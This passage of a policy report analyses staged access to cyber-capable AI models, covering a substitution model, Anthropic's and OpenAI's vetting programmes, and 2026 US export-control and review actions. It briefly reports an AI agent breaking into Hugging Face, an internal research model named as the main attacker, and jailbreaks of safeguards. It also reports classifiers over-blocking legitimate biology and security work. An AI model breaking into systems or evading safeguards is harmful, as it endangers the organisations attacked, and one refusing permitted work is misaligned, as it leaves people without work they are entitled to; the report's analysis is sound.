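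Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the laboratory hosts the model and decides who may use it. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and everyone else gets it after a set period. Under the other two, the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions.

If the laboratory withholds the model, the other groups wait until they get an adequate substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary, develop their own, or use another company's release. Commey assumes that the chance of success in the next month is the same however long a group has already waited, which gives an exponential waiting time. If the rate is λ a year, the probability of having a substitute by time t is

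Pr(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ years. The rates for separate routes add up. If theft contributed 0.15 a year, distillation 0.30 and rivals' releases 0.50, the total would be 0.95.

That total is Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years. The baseline rate for defenders is 0.70, which means about 1.43 years. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured either. Adversaries could plausibly be faster if they have more to gain or are better at getting round controls.

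In Proposition 1 Commey adds up the time that each group spends with the capability under controlled access, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, the total is

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

At the baseline ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, compared with 2.86 for someone with the model from the start. Restriction therefore puts adversaries ahead by about 0.18 of a discounted year, or roughly two months, because the advantage goes to whichever group finds substitutes faster.

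### What release would add for each group

Policymakers may care more about a particular date, and Proposition 2 covers that case. Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately. By time t, it has made a difference only to people who would still have been without a substitute, so the expected gain for a group is

ΔC = q e^(−λt),

where q measures how useful the model is to that group. The table shows the gain at the baseline rates if the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

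| Group | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic attackers with no substitute (λ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one year of restriction, about 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute anyway, so defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, because release gives them almost the full capability.

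The defenders' advantage over sophisticated adversaries is fragile even in Commey's own baseline, where the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). With those values, release adds more to the adversaries in about the first seven months and more to the defenders after that. In another of Commey's cases, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2. Release after a year in that case adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

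Judging a release also requires deciding how much these gains matter. Suppose, as a rough exercise, that the three groups count equally and the model is equally useful to each. After one year, release adds 0.50 to defence and 1.39 to attack (0.39 plus 1.00). For the release to prevent as much harm as it causes, a unit of defence would have to prevent about 2.8 times as much harm as a unit of attack causes, before counting the disadvantage of being unable to take the weights back.

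### How fast substitution has to be

If adversaries are about to get the capability anyway, withholding it prevents little of the harm they will do. In Proposition 3 Commey works out how fast they must find substitutes for publication to beat controlled access. Let Ψ be the welfare from publishing minus the welfare from control. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in a straight line with capability,

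Ψ(λ) = Ψ(0) + (αq/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ).

Here λ and q belong to the sophisticated adversaries, and α converts their capability into harm. Ψ(0) is the balance if they could never get a substitute. The second term is the harm they would have done anyway with a substitute, which no longer counts against publishing. It can never exceed αq/ρ. If Ψ(0) is negative, and its size is a fraction θ of that maximum, publishing wins once adversaries' rate passes

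λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

With ρ at 0.35 and an invented θ of 0.6, publishing is better than control if adversaries find substitutes at a rate above 0.525 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of 1.9 years. With θ at 0.8, the threshold rises to 1.4 a year, an average wait of under nine months. At the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, publishing is better only if θ is below about 0.73. There may also be no threshold, because if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are bad enough, θ is 1 or more and control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If the other benefits of openness are large enough, publishing is better even when adversaries never find a substitute.

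### Whether a head start works

A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, Proposition 5 gives the probability of success:

Pr = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The next table uses Commey's baseline of 0.95 for the adversaries. The first deployment rate is Commey's assumption, and the second is a slower rate assumed for comparison.

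| Assumed deployment rate | Three-month window | Twelve-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a year (average 4.8 months) | 42% | 70% |
| 1 a year (average 12 months) | 20% | 44% |

Even an endless window would succeed only 72% of the time at the faster rate and 51% at the slower one, because adversaries sometimes succeed before defenders do. A laboratory that has already given defenders a year would therefore do more good by helping them install patches than by extending the window. The probability also describes one representative deployment, but a window can succeed for a large software company and do nothing for a hospital that never got the model or the patch.

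Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about head starts. In their model, the laboratory chooses how long a head start to give defenders, and then an attacker and a defender race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker still has fewer steps. When both sides always had the same model, attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The best head start for Mythos Preview, 168 days, brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

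The attackers in that model cannot get a substitute during the window, but at Commey's baseline rate, about 35% of them would have one within 168 days. The length of the window also depends on how many software flaws the model includes. It was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks (168 days) with two, and real software has far more. Landolt and colleagues estimated how good each AI model was at each step by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts and averaging the answers, so the 168-day figure is much less precise than it looks.

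### How much depends on the assumptions

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but one open-weight release can supply both groups on the same day. Shared events like this don't affect Propositions 1 and 2, which use each group's rate separately, but they lower the chance that adversaries have a substitute when defenders don't. After one year, that chance is 30% if the waits are independent. It would be 18% if shared events made up 0.5 of each group's rate.

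The constant rate is also doubtful, because it implies that about a fifth of sophisticated adversaries find a substitute for a brand-new model within three months. If rivals need at least six months to build anything comparable, and nobody steals the weights, a six-month window at Commey's deployment rate succeeds 71% of the time instead of 60%. Restriction would then work better at first than Commey's formulas suggest, but could stop working suddenly when a rival releases its model.

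Commey's model treats access as all or nothing, but real substitutes are often good for one job and useless for another. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. For that job an open model was better than a stronger closed one. According to OpenAI's investigation, the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI had kept internal. Commey's baseline nevertheless sets the one-off losses from controlled access at zero, and raising that figure makes control look worse.

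Some users may also lack the hardware to run a published model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for its Kimi K3 model, which a state agency can get more easily than a small charity can. When Commey allows for delays in putting a model to use, at the baseline values, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

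With the baseline numbers in Commey's model, a defender-first window scores best at −1.067, followed by open weights with safeguards (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and minimally restricted weights (−1.955). The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because the model caps the window at two years. Safeguards help this much, even though experts can remove them, because Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI only 13% less useful to defenders.

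Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Its share was 2.5% when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Controlled access can still be the better policy when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, if enough people would misuse a model that anyone can download.

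The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months for cyber tasks in July 2026. Such measurements don't settle the matter, because they only compare release dates. A criminal group or a hospital may need much longer to put a released model to use, or may find another route sooner. Commey lists what researchers would need to measure instead, including how long each group waits, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who could do nothing without a public release.

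## How developers chose who could use their strongest models

Since early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have each run something close to Commey's defender-first window, so we can now compare some real dates and counts with the assumed ones. At first, Anthropic individually selected about 50 organisations, while OpenAI offered to check the identity of thousands of applicants. By December their rules had become much more alike.

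### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that 11 outside partners would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said that more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name, also had access, bringing the total to at least 52. Some accounts give a figure of about 40, probably because they count only the second group, and Anthropic itself later said roughly 50.

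Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start and because it had no reliable way to stop the public from misusing the model. Mythos Preview had found software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. One that it found on its own, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable model.

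Price was a minor obstacle for the partners. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations if they shared it equally, and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A job with two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $75, compared with $24 on Fable 5.2. Companies outside the programme could not buy access.

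Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to just over 200. Many came from industries such as power, water and healthcare, which had few members in the first group, and Anthropic required each of them to meet its security standards before starting.

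A week later, on 9 June, 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to paying users and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing's members. Like the current pair, the two models differed only in their safeguards, and Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Many partners had a lead of more than 63 days over the public, because they had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Three days after launch, a US export-control order suspended both models, and Fable 5's users did not regain access until July.

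Anthropic's public release came sooner than its statements had suggested. On 22 May the company wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. It repeated this on 2 June, and CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release such models to the general public. Seven days later Anthropic called its safeguards robust enough. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on almost any request, and had not found one, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. That much testing is unlikely to have been done in a week, so the safeguards were probably well advanced when Anthropic described them as not yet developed, and such statements can be a poor guide to how long the public will wait for access.

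### What Fable's users could not do

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate could be much higher in a particular profession. If virology labs accounted for 40 of every 1,000 sessions and all 40 were passed to the older model, the overall rate could still be only 4%. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to the weaker model.

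Biologists lost the most, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Useful requests are hard to separate from dangerous ones in this field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and that making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. The company argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people who don't work in biology.

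On 7 August Anthropic introduced a new classifier that cut these interruptions by about 85%. Fable could now explain a blood test or help a student with cell biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and the company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. When it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would still have to use Opus models.

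Protein design offers some evidence of what labs without Mythos were missing. Mythos 5.1, the next version, designed proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, the first step in developing many drugs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly 50% of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. The Opus models may also beat the typical rate, in which case a lab without Mythos would lose less than the gap between those figures. The Life Sciences Verification Program had only just enrolled its first participants when Mythos 5.1 came out.

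Ordinary customers got access for security work sooner. Anthropic let them use Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, to look for software flaws, but not to write exploits (working attacks that use those flaws) or to scan programs whose source code they don't have. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Fable 5.1 was on sale by early October, at most about six months after the Glasswing announcement, and gave ordinary customers a model of this class that would search their code for flaws. They still don't have one that will write exploits, which security teams use to prove that a flaw is real and worth fixing first.

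### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI had started vetting users before Glasswing. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI set out plans to admit hundreds of security teams as well as individual defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

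Identity checks let in far more people than Anthropic's choice of partners did, but gave most of them only a middle level of access. In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security programme that CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called more open than Anthropic's but still carefully gated. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with more precise safeguards, for jobs such as reviewing code or analysing malware. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber to carry out authorised attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses.

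IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists eight launch partners, and at least four of them (Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) were already in Glasswing. Some large security vendors could therefore use restricted models from two companies, while most defenders could use neither.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which set out the programme's rules at the time of GPT-5.5, lists the factors the company weighs as identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favours a vendor whose product protects thousands of customers over a school protecting only itself. A contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. Maintainers of widely used open-source software could also get help through Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits.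 ITPro counted more than 30 participating projects, including Python and cURL.

Vetted defenders still complained because many were getting frequent refusals from frontier models across the industry, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which covered the August release of GPT-5.6-Cyber. At the time of that release, OpenAI also split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red.

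OpenAI narrowed its top level of access further with its next model, GPT-6 Astra, the first it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra broadly on 3 September, with stronger safeguards, but let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that only some of the customers who had passed OpenAI's checks for the Daybreak Red tier could use it at first,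 although OpenAI promised to extend it to the rest.

The two companies released their models in opposite orders. Anthropic gave defenders the unrestricted version first and released a restricted one to the public 63 days later. OpenAI started by selling a restricted version to the public, and most vetted defenders waited at least 63 days for the specialised one. The matching numbers are a coincidence. In both cases, a few dozen organisations or fewer got the full capability before anyone else.

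Those organisations are also customers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical revenue stream, and Axios observed in June that selective access lets both companies make money from hacking capabilities they consider too risky to sell to everyone. A security vendor with early access can build products its competitors can't match, so vendors have a reason to lobby for access even if they have no flaws of their own to fix. Choosing partners is therefore a commercial decision as well as a safety one.

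OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an early version for selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. Under its later rules, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity and institutional affiliation, and to show that their research fits the institution's mission. A postdoc at a university can meet those conditions more easily than a biologist between jobs.

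### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The most detailed results come from open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how many high- or critical-severity flaws had reached each stage.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
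| Confirmed as real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that maintainers asked to see unchecked, so each row is not simply a part of the one above.)

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. This is partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that nobody announced. But serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

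Companies with their own engineers fixed flaws faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic does not give their severity, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75. Still, these companies could fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer, which seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

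Mozilla's results with its Firefox browser come closer to a test of the model itself. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6. The same organisation searched the same browser both times, which rules out many other explanations for the increase, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

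In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla classed as high severity. Some may be in code written after the spring. But if most are older, Mozilla used its head start with Mythos to fix hundreds of flaws and still had dozens that a stronger model could find seven months later. GPT-6 Cyber also turned 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same setup. This evidence suggests that defenders would need a defender-first window with each new model, rather than just once.

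None of these counts measures how many attacks the restrictions prevented. Measuring that would require comparing Glasswing's members with similar organisations that had no access. Anthropic picked companies whose software many others depend on, and such companies tend to have large security teams, so they would probably have patched more flaws than average even without Mythos. Nobody can observe what criminals would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April. Some people did get into the model without authorisation, but a few known intrusions are not enough to estimate what thousands of users would have tried.

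The June expansion provides a rough comparison, because the 150 newcomers waited eight weeks longer than the first 50. A researcher could check whether attackers breached the newcomers more often than the first 50 during April and May. But the groups came from different industries, and successful attacks are rare and often go undetected for months. Anthropic could get a better comparison by holding a lottery for its backlog of applications from professional testing teams. If it chose at random which qualified applicants got access first, those still waiting would form a fair comparison group.

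### Who could apply by December 2026

Glasswing had no published entry requirements for companies to meet. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has published requirements. The table compares both with OpenAI's programme, using OpenAI's rules from the time of GPT-5.5.

| Programme | Who decides | Published criteria | After a rejection |
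|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October) | Anthropic, after talks with the US government | Importance of the organisation's software; security standards | No published appeal |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top level | Identity, evidence of security work, and security controls that tighten at each level | Reapply after seven days |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Identity, risk, intended use, benefit to wider security | No published appeal |

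The new rules let independent researchers apply for Mythos, which they could not do under Glasswing. But Anthropic limits them to the lowest level of access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. A freelance tester who breaks into clients' systems with their permission needs the next level, which only organisations can apply for. Working for clients also requires a separate approval.

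Small organisations have a different problem, because meeting the requirements takes some technical skill. From 15 December, even the lowest level requires logins that resist phishing and rules out the long-lived passwords that programs often use to connect to Anthropic's service. These precautions are sensible for a model that criminals want to steal access to, but a bank can meet them more easily than a rural clinic with one part-time IT worker.

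Both companies try to reach such places indirectly. Since 21 August, Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan the code of customers on Enterprise plans. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model any other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets an attacker steer the model towards something harmful. Anthropic was also working with security vendors to put Mythos inside their products, and it set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. Under OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer gets the result.

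This may be better for the clinic than direct access, since it has nobody to run Mythos. Researchers lose more, because they often need to ask questions that no product designer anticipated. The arrangement also leaves customers dependent on the vendors the AI companies have approved.

Foreign agencies had to wait for access as well. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO received Mythos Preview in the June expansion, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The American companies in the first group had received it eight weeks earlier. Foreign agencies had to wait again when Mythos 5.1 came out, because Anthropic at first offered it only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the US government on admitting others. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's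 members to the access level where US officials help review each application. A European agency that wants to use Mythos at that level to test a European power grid therefore needs to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government.

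## How the US government came to influence release

Anthropic consulted US officials about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but chose its partners itself. By the end of June, the government had forced the company's two newest models off the market and was approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. Both steps came within a month of an executive order that disclaims any power to license AI models.

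### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the government published it three days later in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers. The part about new AI models gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework.

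The test measures only how well a model can hack. A model that passes a threshold, which is also classified, becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models qualify. A model that was superb at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose the trusted partners who will use it early. The stated purposes of early access are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

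The order sets the government's own access period at up to 30 days before the developer plans to release a model "to other trusted partners". It does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If officials get a model on 1 March, partners get it on 31 March, and the developer puts it on sale on 30 May, the public gets it 90 days after the government. Summaries often get the government's period wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, described it as up to 30 days before a model's broader release.

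Another clause directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations find it hardest to meet the AI companies' own entry requirements. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who will pay for the extra services. The briefing also warns that the review could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

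The order also states that this part does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that officials leave off the partner list can't use the order to challenge that decision.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the government used a different and much stronger power. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it sent the company an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The bar covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including any who might have helped to fix the problem.

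In principle, American citizens could have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them, AFP reported in *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026). An email address, payment card or internet connection may show roughly where a customer is, but not their citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check because hundreds of employees may share one. Even a good identity check would have let some foreign nationals through. If a million had tried to get in and the check had wrongly passed one in 1,000, Anthropic would have broken the directive 1,000 times. Anthropic instead switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

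In a guide for clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. The directive could work this quickly only because Anthropic had never published the models' weights.

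The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had heard about a jailbreak, in which someone asked Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

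That is a strong argument against recalling every model that someone manages to jailbreak. It is weaker for Fable, because the same jailbreak can be more dangerous when the model is better at hacking. The important question is what Fable did once someone had got past its safeguards. Only Anthropic, which wanted its product back, has given a detailed account of that. Officials may have had evidence that they did not show the company.

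Anthropic repeated that government officials should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let vetted cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a formal request for government records by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, says that officials did not disclose which organisations they had approved and that they lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Fable, the version with cybersecurity safeguards, returned to the public on 1 July, five days after Mythos, the version without them. This order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, since it knew who the Mythos users were but could not know who would use Fable.

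Many of the customers who lost access had nothing to do with hacking. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) describes one of them, Legion LegalTech, which builds AI litigation software for lawyers. The company went to court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

With Fable still offline, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

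OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, all in the United States, instead of launching it generally as planned. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented the arrangement as a short-term step towards a wider release, and objected to making it the long-term default because that would keep the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

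Officials had some reason for concern. On one test of exploiting software flaws, OpenAI found the largest version, Sol, competitive with Mythos Preview. But Sol was less capable than that comparison suggests. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own.

The request also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, at half the price. A job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $8 on Terra. For most ordinary work, withholding Terra delayed a price cut more than a new capability. Security work may be different, since both models did much better on another hacking test when OpenAI gave them more time to reason.

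On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI then released all three versions to the public.

### How long people waited, and what anyone learned

| Who waited | Model | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted cyber defenders | Mythos 5 | 12 to 26 June | 14 days |
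| Paying users | Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Customers outside the preview | GPT-5.6 | 26 June to reported clearance on 8 July | 12 days |

The last figure is a minimum, because a launch follows its clearance. None of these days came from the executive order's 30-day period, because officials did not finish the framework until the end of July.

The delays for Fable and GPT-5.6 overlapped, and each model was a partial substitute for the other, so their sum of 31 days overstates the loss to customers. A programmer who would have been happy with either model waited only until 1 July. Customers also still had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the new models' improvements over those.

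Anthropic's own caution had kept the public waiting more than three times as long as the government's 19-day suspension. It released Fable 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. But withdrawing a product does a different kind of damage from releasing it late, because some customers will already have built it into their work. The timing was also expensive for Anthropic. If a model earns most of its profit in its first 20 weeks, the suspension took up nearly 14% of that period.

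Officials kept most of what they learned in return private. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Describing a working jailbreak could help attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable. But officials could say whether a jailbreak had led to serious harm without explaining how to repeat it.

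OpenAI expected the preview of GPT-5.6 to show whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. Twenty companies can help a lot with the second question. If they send 100,000 requests and the safeguards wrongly block one in 1,000, OpenAI has about 100 mistakes to study. They help much less with the first, because companies vetted by the government are the least likely to attempt an attack. Outside experts also tried to break the safeguards during the preview, but OpenAI could have paid them to do that without making everyone else wait for permission.

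### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, and the next day it went through the document with a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It did not plan to publish the framework. An official defended the secrecy in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that a document need not go to everyone just because it is unclassified.

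Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit its own employees' access.

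Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, since an early version may behave differently from the finished one, but it also makes the review more likely to delay release. The government can test a model without causing delay while the developer completes, say, 30 days of its own testing, but once the model is otherwise ready, each further day of review postpones its release by a day.

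The limit on employees could burden developers the most, because AI companies use each new model to help build the next. It gives a developer a reason to delay submitting a model or to keep it in-house. Under the order, the government gets access before a planned release to partners, so the 30 days never start for a model that the developer doesn't plan to release, and that model could avoid review altogether.

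Smaller companies have other complaints. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some developers of open models, which the framework excludes, fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion spares these developers the delay, but it also means that the framework doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes fears that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about. Because the review is voluntary, secrecy in this respect works against the government's aim.

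In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. By then Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

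The refusal was informative because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which is dated 30 October and contains 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework. Another is a draft of the executive order, which the government offered as its record on the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are emails and one letter to AI companies naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

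Those messages run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Officials were therefore still approving partners months after the June emergency. The government also said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers proposed customers and officials approved them, which would fit the joint selection described in the order.

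Outsiders cannot tell how many organisations officials cleared in the 28 messages, or how many they turned down. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place on the list as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, but the government has published no criteria for getting one, and companies know more about how to apply for Anthropic's verification programme than for the government's.

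### Foreign users and allied governments

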